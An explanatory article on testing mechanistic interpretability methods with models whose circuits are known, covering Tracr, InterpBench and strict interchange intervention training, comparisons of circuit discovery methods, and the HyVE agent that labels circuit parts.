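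The published circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small has 26 heads and leaves out the MLP layers. It has more than half as many heads as all 84 InterpBench circuits combined. The InterpBench circuits average about two parts each.

InterpBench's model for this task is much simpler. Gupta and colleagues reduced the published explanation to three kinds of head. The first detects a repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. They assigned each step to a whole layer of a model with six layers and four heads per layer. Khan and colleagues left the task out of their benchmark because the language models they were testing might have memorized the published analysis.

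Circuits in trained models can be smaller than the one in GPT-2 small. Khan and colleagues also studied how Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, adds three numbers. The circuit they used had ten parts, as many as the largest circuit in their benchmark. They deliberately kept four parts that looked important but had little effect when ablated, so fewer than ten parts contribute much to the addition.

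One head in this circuit can carry the third number to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating this head alone does not reduce accuracy, but ablating it after removing two other heads that do the same job causes a significant further drop. Compiled models have no such backup because Tracr builds each operation once. A method that tests parts one at a time could therefore do well on compiled models and still miss this head in Llama.

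### What the tasks leave out

None of the tasks requires a model to estimate probabilities. A RASP program has one correct output for each input, whereas a language model completing "John gave a drink to" assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and both "Mary" and "the" are reasonable continuations. Of InterpBench's 85 RASP-based models, three output a number, such as the fraction of x's, and the other 82 choose from a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues note that when the answers come from a fixed set, Tracr only ensures that the correct one gets the highest score. The other answers' scores have no intended meaning, so a method cannot be tested on whether it explains them.

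The inputs are also short. An input of ten items is shorter than the John-and-Mary sentence, and language models routinely work with thousands of tokens. Tracr can compile programs for longer inputs, but the resulting model is larger. InterpBench includes a second version of `frac_prevs` with a greater maximum input length.

The models store very little knowledge. Their MLP layers store lists that could be called facts, such as spam words or prime numbers, but the models look up each entry from a single token. No task involves recalling a fact from a combination of words, as a language model does when it completes "The capital of France is".

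Each model performs only one task, which Gupta and colleagues name as a limitation because predicting the next word involves many subtasks at once. In a language model, a head that moves a name in one sentence may do something else in the next, and a researcher has to separate the two uses. In InterpBench, each part either belongs to the model's only circuit or has almost no influence on the answer.

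## Making compiled models resemble trained ones

Compiled models also differ internally from trained ones. Most of their weights and most of their activations, the values a model computes on a given input, are zero. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable in every layer, even in layers that don't use it.

Lindner and colleagues note that trained models compress their representations and probably reuse the same dimensions for several features. Tracr models, by contrast, have no superposition, which is when a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

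An explanation method could exploit this tidiness. For example, a method that reported every part with any nonzero weights would find the exact circuit of the compiled `frac_prevs` model, because the two unused layers contribute nothing. On GPT-2 small, the same method would report the whole network. A researcher could also read the variables directly from the activations, because Tracr aligns them with individual coordinates. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates would hide the variables, but they would still be at right angles to each other, with no superposition.

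### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. They used a single matrix W with D rows and d columns. When a layer writes to the residual stream, W turns its D numbers into d numbers, and when a layer reads from the stream, the transposed matrix Wᵀ turns the stream's d numbers back into D. Training changes only W and leaves the weights Tracr compiled fixed.

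Each row of W is the direction in which the smaller space stores one of the original dimensions. A layer can read one dimension without picking up another if their rows are at right angles; otherwise, its reading of each includes some of the other. Suppose W stores three position indices in a plane, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. At position 0, a layer reads 1 for index 0 and −1/2 for each of the other two. The reading for index 0 is still the largest, so three dimensions can fit into two as long as only one of them is active at a time.

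Training chooses W to minimise the average over inputs x of

L_out(x) + L_layer(x).

The first term compares the compressed model's answer with the compiled model's answer. It is the squared error for numerical answers and the cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, for categorical ones. The second term compares the two models layer by layer:

L_layer(x) = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))².

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same layer in the compressed model. This term adds a penalty for intermediate results that differ from the program's. Without it, the compressed model could reach the right answers by any method.

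For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 before performance suffered. Lindner and colleagues looked at a version with 8 dimensions to see what W had kept. The input dimension for the letter x, the variable `is_x` and the answer mostly had their own directions. W had dropped the dimensions for a, b and c, which does no harm because the program only checks whether a letter is x. The position indices overlapped, as in the example with three arrows. The directions for the letter x and for `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, probably because the two carry almost the same information.

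For comparison, they also compressed the model with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, regardless of which variables the program uses. It did not make the same selection.

The sorting program `sort_unique` turned out differently. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the compiled model's. Lindner and colleagues compared the outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average stayed around 0.8.

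They traced the difference to `target_pos`, each item's place in the sorted list. The compressed model seems to store it as a single number instead of categorically. It apparently moves items to their places in a different way, even though the second term of the loss penalised this kind of change.

Compressing the model this way spoils it as a test case. Suppose a method for finding where and how a network stores its variables correctly reports that the compressed model stores the target position as a single number. Tracr's notes list a separate dimension for each position, so a researcher checking against them would mark the answer wrong. Lindner and colleagues concede that the notes are no longer an exact ground truth after compression, but add that such discrepancies could reveal how networks naturally represent things.

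The training could have had more freedom, for instance a separate matrix for each layer or more weights to adjust. The compressed model might then have looked more natural, but it would have had more ways to depart from the program. Gupta and colleagues also object that compression doesn't change the model's structure, because parts that contain only zeros before compression still contain only zeros afterwards.

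### Training a new network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled model only as a teacher and trained a new transformer to copy it part by part. They made the InterpBench models with this procedure, which they call Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT). SIIT extends interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2022.

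Before training, each part of the compiled model is assigned to a part of the new network that will do the same job. Each MLP layer is assigned to the MLP layer at the same depth, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new network's remaining heads and MLP layers are outside the circuit.

Training then uses three losses and pairs of inputs, each made up of a base b and a source s. H is the compiled model, L is the new network and y is the correct answer on b. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M after an interchange intervention on part V.

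- The interchange loss compares IntInv(H, b, s, V) with IntInv(L, b, s, V′), where V is a part of the compiled model and V′ is the corresponding part of the new network.
- The strictness loss compares y with IntInv(L, b, s, U), where U is a part outside the circuit.
- The behaviour loss compares y with L(b), the network's ordinary output.

The sorting program illustrates all three. If the base is 3, 1, 2 and the source is 1, 2, 3, both have the same sorted answer, but the target positions are 2, 0, 1 for the base and 0, 1, 2 for the source.

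| Loss | What the test swaps | Output the network should give |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | the MLP layer that computes the target positions | 3, 1, 2 |
| Strictness | a part outside the circuit | 1, 2, 3 |
| Behaviour | nothing | 1, 2, 3 |

In the interchange test, the source's target positions leave every item where it is, so the compiled model returns the list unsorted. The new network has to return the same unsorted list. A network that sorted by another method might well return 1, 2, 3, and the loss would penalise it for that.

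Ordinary interchange training has the interchange and behaviour losses but not the strictness loss, so it never tests the parts outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a compiled model that computes 3x + 2 and a new network with three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit part outputs 3x, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three plus 2. For x = 1 the answer is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, which is correct. Swapping in the circuit part's value for x = 5 gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, as it would in the compiled model. The network passes every test in ordinary interchange training because the outputs of the other two parts always cancel.

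Yet the other two parts can affect the output. Swapping in the second part's value for x = 5 gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 when the answer should still be 5. A discovery method that reported this part would be right that it affects the output, but would be marked wrong against the answer key. The strictness loss is meant to prevent such cases. In tests on 16 tasks, networks from ordinary interchange training often had parts outside the circuit with large effects on the output, while the strictly trained networks did not.

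For these 16 tasks, Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed 100% of the interchange and strictness tests on a separate set of inputs. This usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

The procedure changed for the 69 models added later. The original strictness loss swaps one outside part at a time, so it can miss cases where two outside heads both hold a copy of the answer. Swapping either one does no damage because the other still supplies the answer. The newer version swaps each outside part with a probability of 50%, so it often swaps both heads at once. The later models pass nearly all tests. Their lowest score on the strictness test is 99.6%, for the histogram program.

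Ruling out backup mechanisms makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the networks less like language models, which do contain backups. Llama-3-8B's addition circuit, for example, has one.

The answer key for an SIIT model is also coarser than the one for a Tracr model. Training determines which head or MLP layer carries out each step, but not how the network stores the result or whether a head does its work through its attention pattern or through the information it copies. Because the key doesn't specify an encoding, the change of encoding that spoiled the compressed sorting model would not matter here, but the key also cannot be used to grade a method that claims to find the encoding.

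### A name-finding model with a known circuit

SIIT doesn't have to start from a RASP program. For the John-and-Mary task, Gupta and colleagues wrote the simplified three-step explanation by hand and trained a small transformer to follow it. They applied the interchange and strictness losses to the last word of the sentence, where the name belongs, and an ordinary prediction loss to the other words. They weighted the last-word losses ten times as heavily as the prediction loss.

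The effects of parts inside and outside the circuit differ far more clearly in the trained model than in GPT-2 small, where they overlap. In the trained model, swapping the median part inside the circuit changes the output in 99% of cases, while swapping any part outside it changes the output in at most 0.1%.

This makes the small model a much better test for discovery methods. It doesn't show whether the published explanation of GPT-2 small is correct, because the training would have made the small model follow a wrong explanation just as easily.

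### Do the parts outside the circuit stay out of it?

Because the training uses interchange interventions, Gupta and colleagues also tested the 16 main models with two methods it did not use, average and zero ablation. For five of the models, the table gives the largest effect of any part outside the circuit, measured as the share of outputs that changed. For the two programs that output fractions, only changes of at least 0.05 count.

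| Task | Interchange | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| `pair_balance` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracting unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Spam detection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Classifying words by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Interchanging or averaging the parts outside the circuit has almost no effect in any of the 16 models. But in half of the models, zeroing at least one outside part changes some outputs. In the `pair_balance` model, zeroing the median outside part changes 75% of outputs. The oddest result is in the spam detector, where zeroing the part inside the circuit changes no outputs but zeroing one of the outside parts changes a tenth of them.

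The strictness loss explains much of this. It requires that the output stay the same when the activity of a part outside the circuit is replaced with its activity on another input. A part can meet that requirement by adding the same amount every time. If a head always adds 0.3 to the answer and a later layer always subtracts 0.3, then swapping or averaging the head's activity changes nothing, but zeroing it makes the answer 0.3 too low. Most of the outside parts that have large effects when zeroed do vary little from input to input. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but the unreliability of zero ablation could also explain them. They also found a few outside parts whose role they could not explain.

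When Gupta and colleagues replaced all outside parts with their averages at once, accuracy fell in most models. The 14 models that choose from a fixed set of answers kept between 63% and 100%. The `pair_balance` model kept 53%, and the `frac_prevs` model got nothing right. When answers could be off by up to 0.25, the `frac_prevs` model was right 84% of the time, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

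Researchers use this experiment to test the faithfulness of circuits in trained models. For `frac_prevs`, the proposed circuit is the one the network was trained to have, and it fails the test completely. Either the test is too harsh or the circuit is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues favour the first explanation, because ablating many parts at once can push a network into states it never normally enters, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem. But replacing a part with its average changes nothing if its output is the same on every input, so at least some of the parts outside the circuit must vary. These 16 models also come from the older procedure, which tested outside parts one at a time and could have missed their combined effects.

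A smaller flaw in the other direction appears in the model for the identity task, which returns its input unchanged. The key counts one part of this model as inside the circuit, but swapping that part has no effect. A method that left it out would lose points for an answer that is arguably better than the key.

### How natural the new models are

Gupta and colleagues compared the strictly trained models with "natural" ones, transformers that learned the same tasks from examples alone. For `frac_prevs`, they drew histograms of the weights in the output matrix of the first MLP layer and compared them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They also ran the circuit discovery program ACDC on the models for five tasks, averaged out the parts it rejected at various settings, and recorded how accuracy changed. The last column below gives the correlation between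 these changes and those in the natural models, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of model | Distance from natural weights | Correlation with natural models |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary interchange training | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of training produce models much closer to natural ones than Tracr does. Ordinary interchange training comes slightly closer on both measures, perhaps because it doesn't constrain the parts outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues caution that the differences between the two are too small to support any substantial claim. The strictness loss may make models somewhat less realistic, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

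Both measures are limited. Shuffling the weights within a matrix would stop the network from working but leave the histogram unchanged. The second measure is more informative because it depends on how the network responds to interventions, but it covers only five tasks and one discovery program.

The models also remain unnatural in ways that neither measure captures. They inherit Tracr's lack of layer normalisation. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients, which indicate how much small changes inside the network affect the loss, are very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. This could put gradient-based discovery methods at a disadvantage. Each model also does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, which is one of the main differences between compiled and trained models.

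### How often the method fails on new programs

A benchmark made with SIIT contains only the models that trained successfully. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) give a rare count of the models whose training failed. They wanted to train a neural network to recognise circuits in other networks, but InterpBench had too few different examples.

Part of the problem was that many InterpBench circuits are the same. For example, squaring a number and taking its sine both need a single MLP layer. Tan and colleagues considered 84 RASP-based models and set aside 48 because their circuits had exactly the same connections as those of eight others. They dropped another model because the released version was defective.

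To get more examples, they took 30 tasks from TracrBench, compiled the programs and trained a new transformer for each with InterpBench's procedure. They then reloaded each trained model and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Only eight of the 30 tasks produced a usable model. For 21 others the trained transformer failed the check, and for the remaining one the program did not compile within the time limit.

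This high failure rate matters for anyone who hopes to build larger test cases this way, especially if larger programs fail more often. Tan and colleagues do not break down the 21 failures by program size where they report them, so that link is unproven, but the sizes of the eight models that passed hint at it. Five belong to a group in which no circuit has more than four nodes and three connections. They count each part's inputs and outputs as separate nodes, so such a circuit has room for one MLP layer between the model's input and output. Two of the other three models have circuits of at least ten nodes.

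Five of the eight circuits are tiny, which is informative only if most of the 30 candidates were larger, and they probably were. About three quarters of the TracrBench programs that InterpBench already included handle each position separately, compared with about half of all TracrBench programs, so the remaining programs must rely more on attention. If the 30 candidates came from this remainder, the failures were probably mostly programs that move information between positions. That would fit the idea that harder programs fail more often, but the evidence is indirect, and a program can use attention and still be short.

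Training settings may also explain some failures. Gupta and colleagues chose the weight of the strictness loss separately for each of their main tasks. When they varied this weight and the random starting point on seven tasks, the effect on the results ranged from very small to large. After 20 passes through the training data, accuracy had an average standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A program that fails with one set of settings might succeed with another, or with longer training.

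Programs that rely on attention can work. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 different networks for each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

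Sun and Toneva also compared the networks' internal activity, using a score that is high when two sets of networks are hard to tell apart. Networks made from the same program scored high. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So the networks had acquired more from their programs than just the right answers, which all six programs share.

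These results show that the technique can handle sorting, which none of the InterpBench models does, but they don't contradict the 21 failures. InterpBench's own models met a stricter standard than 96% accuracy, and Sun and Toneva may have trained more than these 600 networks. They also wrote their six programs for a single task with a fixed length of ten, whereas the 30 candidates from TracrBench were 30 different tasks.

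## How explanation methods score on the toy tasks

A circuit discovery method usually scores each connection in a model by how much it seems to matter. In a model built from a program, a researcher knows which connections belong to the circuit and can check whether the method ranks them above the rest. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

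### Scoring a ranking

Take a small model that runs `frac_prevs`. It has one MLP layer, which marks each "x", a head A that averages the marks, and a spare head B in the same layer as A. Counting the input and the output, the model has nine possible connections. Four belong to the circuit, including one from the input to head A, which needs to know the positions. Suppose a method ranks the nine as follows:

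| Rank | Connection | In the circuit? | Circuit connections kept | Other connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to output | yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | MLP to A | yes | 2/4 | 0 |
| 3 | input to MLP | yes | 3/4 | 0 |
| 4 | MLP to output | no | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | input to B | no | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 6 | input to A | yes | 4/4 | 2/5 |
| 7 | B to output | no | 4/4 | 3/5 |
| 8 | MLP to B | no | 4/4 | 4/5 |
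| 9 | input to output | no | 4/4 | 5/5 |

Each row shows the result of keeping every connection down to that rank. The ROC curve plots the fourth column against the fifth. Here its height is 3/4 until the fifth column reaches 2/5, then 1, so the area under it is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it (18 of the 20 possible pairs). A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

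AUROC can overstate how well a method works when the circuit is a small part of the model. For example, if six of a model's 100 connections are in the circuit, a method might rank six wrong connections first and the six right ones next. Each right connection still ranks above 88 of the 94 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.94, but a researcher who kept the top six would have an entirely wrong circuit. Precision (the share of the kept connections that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's connections that were kept) would both be 0.

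The answer key also limits how finely one can score a method. An attention head reads the residual stream as queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and as values, which determine what it copies. Discovery methods score these three inputs separately, but strict training only determines which head does a job. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a method picks any of its three inputs.

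### Four approaches to finding a circuit

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output, cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the connection stays cut for all later tests. Each threshold yields one circuit, which gives one point on the ROC curve, so researchers repeat the search with many thresholds.

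Subnetwork probing attaches a mask to each head and MLP layer. Gradient descent trains the masks to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes them to switch off as many parts as possible. This version doesn't rank connections, so Gupta and colleagues count a connection as found if the method keeps the parts at both ends. An edgewise version gives every connection its own mask.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once, without cutting any. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the error with respect to the value a connection carries:

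estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope at the original value.

EAP's estimate fails when the slope changes between the original value and its replacement. Suppose the error equals u³, where u is the value on the connection, and a researcher replaces u = 0 with u = 1. The error rises by 1, but EAP gives the connection a score of 0 because the slope at u = 0 is 0.

EAP with integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in this example is 0.9975, almost exactly right. Gupta and colleagues also used ten points in their tests.

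### The comparison on InterpBench

Conmy and colleagues had already compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on a few tasks, some of which used compiled Tracr models. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two methods scored about the same. Most of the reference circuits came from manual analysis, so errors in them could have hidden a real difference.

Raw Tracr models also seem to be an easier test than trained models. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both, and for all but five tasks it ranked connections at least as well on the Tracr version as on the trained version.

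InterpBench then compares the methods on its 16 main models. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference. By the paper's convention, an effect size above 0.71 is large and one below 0.56 is negligible.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
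| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and ordinary subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients. Their conclusion that the two are equally good on these tasks is a little too strong, since 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference.

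The last row looks odd because the smallest effect in the table is statistically significant, while a slightly larger one is not. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples. With 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two methods on the same model. With 16 pairs, the smallest possible p-value in such a test is 2/2¹⁶, or 0.000031, which is the value they report for edgewise subnetwork probing against EAP. So ACDC probably beat edgewise subnetwork probing by small margins on most models.

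At least seven of the 16 models also do similar tasks that treat each word separately, such as abbreviating it or checking whether its length is odd. A method that handles one of these models well will probably handle the others well too, so the p-values overstate the amount of independent evidence. On the odd-length task, ACDC did worse than every other method except plain EAP, and Gupta and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

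### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models' very small gradients could explain why ACDC did better than EAP and subnetwork probing. Those two methods rely on gradients, whereas ACDC measures the effect of each cut directly.

This can't be the whole explanation for EAP. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, every EAP score would be too, and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only if some scores shrink more than others, as in the u³ example, where the slope is zero at the starting point of a connection that matters. Averaging the gradient over several points corrects this kind of error, which would fit the good results of EAP with integrated gradients. Subnetwork probing is more sensitive to a uniform reduction, because its masks respond to both the gradient and the penalty, and a weaker gradient gives the penalty more influence.

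### A second comparison with a different ranking

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on another set of 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves. They removed near-duplicates, so no two of these models share a circuit. The models are larger than most in the benchmark, with a median of 262 possible connections and a maximum of 1,520.

The table shows their results. For precision and recall, each method could keep at most as many connections as the true circuit contains.

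| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall | Mean behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients again score highest. But plain EAP, which did clearly worst in the first comparison, now ranks connections better than either version of subnetwork probing. It is hard to say why, because the two comparisons used different models and somewhat different procedures. Still, EAP does not always do poorly on models of this kind.

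ACDC's precision and recall are less encouraging than its AUROC. Its median AUROC was 0.979, but it typically found just over half of the circuit, and about three in ten of the connections it kept were wrong. AUROC can be high despite many mistakes near the top of the ranking because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of its model's connections. These models are tiny compared with any language model, and each was trained to carry out one short program.

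### Scores that need no answer key

The last column of the table shows the circuit performance ratio (CPR), from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. A researcher keeps only the connections in a model that the method ranks highest, measures how much of the model's behaviour remains, and repeats this with larger shares of the connections. CPR is the area under the curve of preserved behaviour against the share of connections kept. A companion score measures how far that curve falls short of full agreement with the model. Neither score requires a known circuit, so researchers can use both on ordinary language models.

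Models with known circuits can show whether a higher behaviour score means that a method recovered more of the true circuit. In Tan and colleagues' results, it often doesn't. For example, ordinary subnetwork probing had a higher CPR than EAP (0.861 against 0.831) but recovered far less of the true circuit (a median of 36% against 59%). This makes sense because subnetwork probing looks for any small set of parts that preserves the behaviour, and Tan and colleagues note that such a set need not contain the known circuit's connections.

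MIB's procedure also affects AUROC because it evaluates circuits at ten fixed sizes, which keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. In the nine-connection example, rounding down means that the first seven sizes keep no connections and the last three keep one, four and nine. Joining the few distinct points with straight lines gives an area of 0.80 for the same ranking that scored 0.90.

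The effect is milder in larger models, but it was enough to change Tan and colleagues' results. ACDC has the highest median AUROC in the table, which uses every available threshold, but EAP with integrated gradients has the highest median with the ten fixed sizes. At the three smallest sizes, so few connections remained that median precision and recall were 0 for every method but one. Tan and colleagues still treat the fixed sizes as their main evaluation, because using every threshold compares curves with very different numbers of points. ACDC and subnetwork probing have at most 16 points from their settings, whereas the other methods have one for every distinct score. A difference of one or two hundredths between the top methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

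### A circuit finder that learns from known circuits

The five methods start from scratch on every model. Tan and colleagues developed Graph Circuit Learning to find out whether a neural network could learn what circuits look like from solved examples and then recognise them in new models.

One reason to try this is that connections can depend on each other. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the increase in error from cutting connections 1 and 2 separately, and δ₁₂ for the increase from cutting both. Tan and colleagues define their interaction as

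I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

If two heads each hold a copy of the answer, cutting either one may leave the error unchanged, while cutting both raises it by 1. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A method that gives each connection a separate score cannot directly represent this interaction.

When two connections feed the same part, Tan and colleagues show that for small changes the interaction is approximately

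Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂,

where Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes in what the two connections carry and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the error at that part's input. In the simplest case, the error is u², u starts at 0 and each change adds 1. Either change alone raises the error by 1 and both together raise it by 4, so the interaction is 2. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative of u² is 2. Plain EAP uses only first derivatives and leaves this term out.

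Graph Circuit Learning therefore uses a graph neural network, in which neighbouring items exchange information. The network receives each connection's activity on an original input and on an altered one, along with gradients. Consecutive connections in the model then exchange information over several rounds, and the network outputs a score for each connection. Tan and colleagues trained it on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on the 16 described above. They checked the programs and circuits for several kinds of similarity so that no test case closely resembled a training case.

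With the ten fixed sizes, the learned finder reached a median AUROC of 0.946, or 0.926 without the exchange of information between connections. When the scoring used every threshold, a different version of the network performed best in training, and removing the exchange lowered its score more, from 0.945 to 0.858. So the graph structure probably helps, but how much depends on the scoring.

The learned finder is not yet better than the older methods. When it could keep no more connections than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.534 and its recall 0.462, both lower than those of ACDC and either version of EAP. Tan and colleagues present the result as preliminary and don't claim that the finder is the strongest method.

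Its training data is another weakness. The 25 training models fall into only seven groups of related cases, which makes it hard to choose among the 46 versions Tan and colleagues tried. One version scored 0.931 in the cross-validation they used for this choice but only 0.816 on the test models. More data would require more models with known circuits, and most attempts to train new ones failed.

They also adapted PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph neural networks. It needs no solved examples and trains a small network on each new model to choose connections that preserve the output. Its median AUROC was 0.950 with the ten fixed sizes but 0.887 with every threshold, a much larger difference than the gap between most of the methods.

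### Recognising the same program in two models

A researcher who has found a correct circuit still doesn't know which program the model runs. Sun and Toneva tested a more modest goal, determining whether two models run the same program without identifying the program. They used the networks they had trained on six sorting and counting programs.

Their procedure starts by making variants of each model that should run the same program, for example by changing parts outside the circuit. It then checks whether model 1's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of model 2, and does the same from model 2's side. If the models run different programs, each should be closer to its own variant, for a count of 2 per round. If they run the same program, each comparison is a toss-up and the count averages 1. The final score is

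1 − |average count − 1|,

which is near 1 for models that can't be told apart and near 0 for models that always can.

This score separated the six programs well, but a researcher who wants to describe a program still has to work out what each part does.

### An agent that explains the parts

Khan and colleagues automated this step with HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent built on a language model. HyVE receives a circuit that someone has already found and up to five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It has to assign each part of the circuit one of the benchmark's five roles, such as indicator or aggregator, describe what the part does, and state the overall task.

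HyVE examines the parts one at a time. For each part, it writes and runs code to observe the part's activity, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. It receives the list of roles only after examining every part, so that the list doesn't influence its hypotheses.

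Khan and colleagues describe a successful HyVE run on the MLP layer of the `frac_prevs` model. HyVE found that the layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its output for other letters, while the outputs for the other letters were less than 0.1 apart. It proposed that the layer marks each "x", and tested this by replacing the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, then doing the reverse. The model's answer shifted by 97% and 99% of the predicted amount. HyVE correctly labelled the layer an indicator and described the task as computing the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

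The roles have fixed answers, so a program can mark them. For the written descriptions, Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the lower score. They checked the judges against two people on ten tasks. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.76 for part descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions. The judges are also two of the models under test, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Taking the lower score limits this bias, because a description needs high scores from both judges to get a high mark.

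| Language model inside HyVE | Roles correct | Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks correct | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that called every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator, without examining any of them, would assign the right role to 104 of the 163 parts, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely above that baseline, and the best result is only 15 points above it. The part descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

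HyVE can describe the task correctly, and so get a good task score, without understanding the circuit. It sees examples of the task and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with what it found inside the model.

Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. They gave Claude Code the same language model and information as HyVE, but no prescribed procedure. Both systems got 76.7% of the task descriptions right, even though Claude Code carried out an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer. HyVE did better on the roles and the part descriptions, so its procedure seems to help with the explanation itself, but the task score didn't reflect this difference.

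### Where the agent goes wrong

The weakest step is usually testing the hypothesis. For a sample of 17 parts, people rated from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the observations and how well the planned experiment would test it. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.94 on the first rating. On the second, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs ended in errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one because of the start token. Claude wrote more reliable code but designed weaker experiments. Khan and colleagues think better software tools could prevent many of these errors without changing the procedure.

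In one run on the spam detector, the agent proposed that an MLP layer collects information from earlier words, which no MLP layer can do. The agent planned to switch off one of the layer's neurons and see whether performance dropped. A drop would have shown that the neuron mattered, but not whether the layer collects information from earlier words, so it would not have revealed the error in the explanation.

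Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the testing stage. Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%, perhaps because so many of its tests never ran. An untested explanation can still be right, but Khan and colleagues don't recommend accepting one for that reason.

### A test on Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then gave HyVE the ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They had no program to use as an answer key, so they worked out each part's role through interventions. Three people compared HyVE's descriptions with these roles and settled the result by majority vote.

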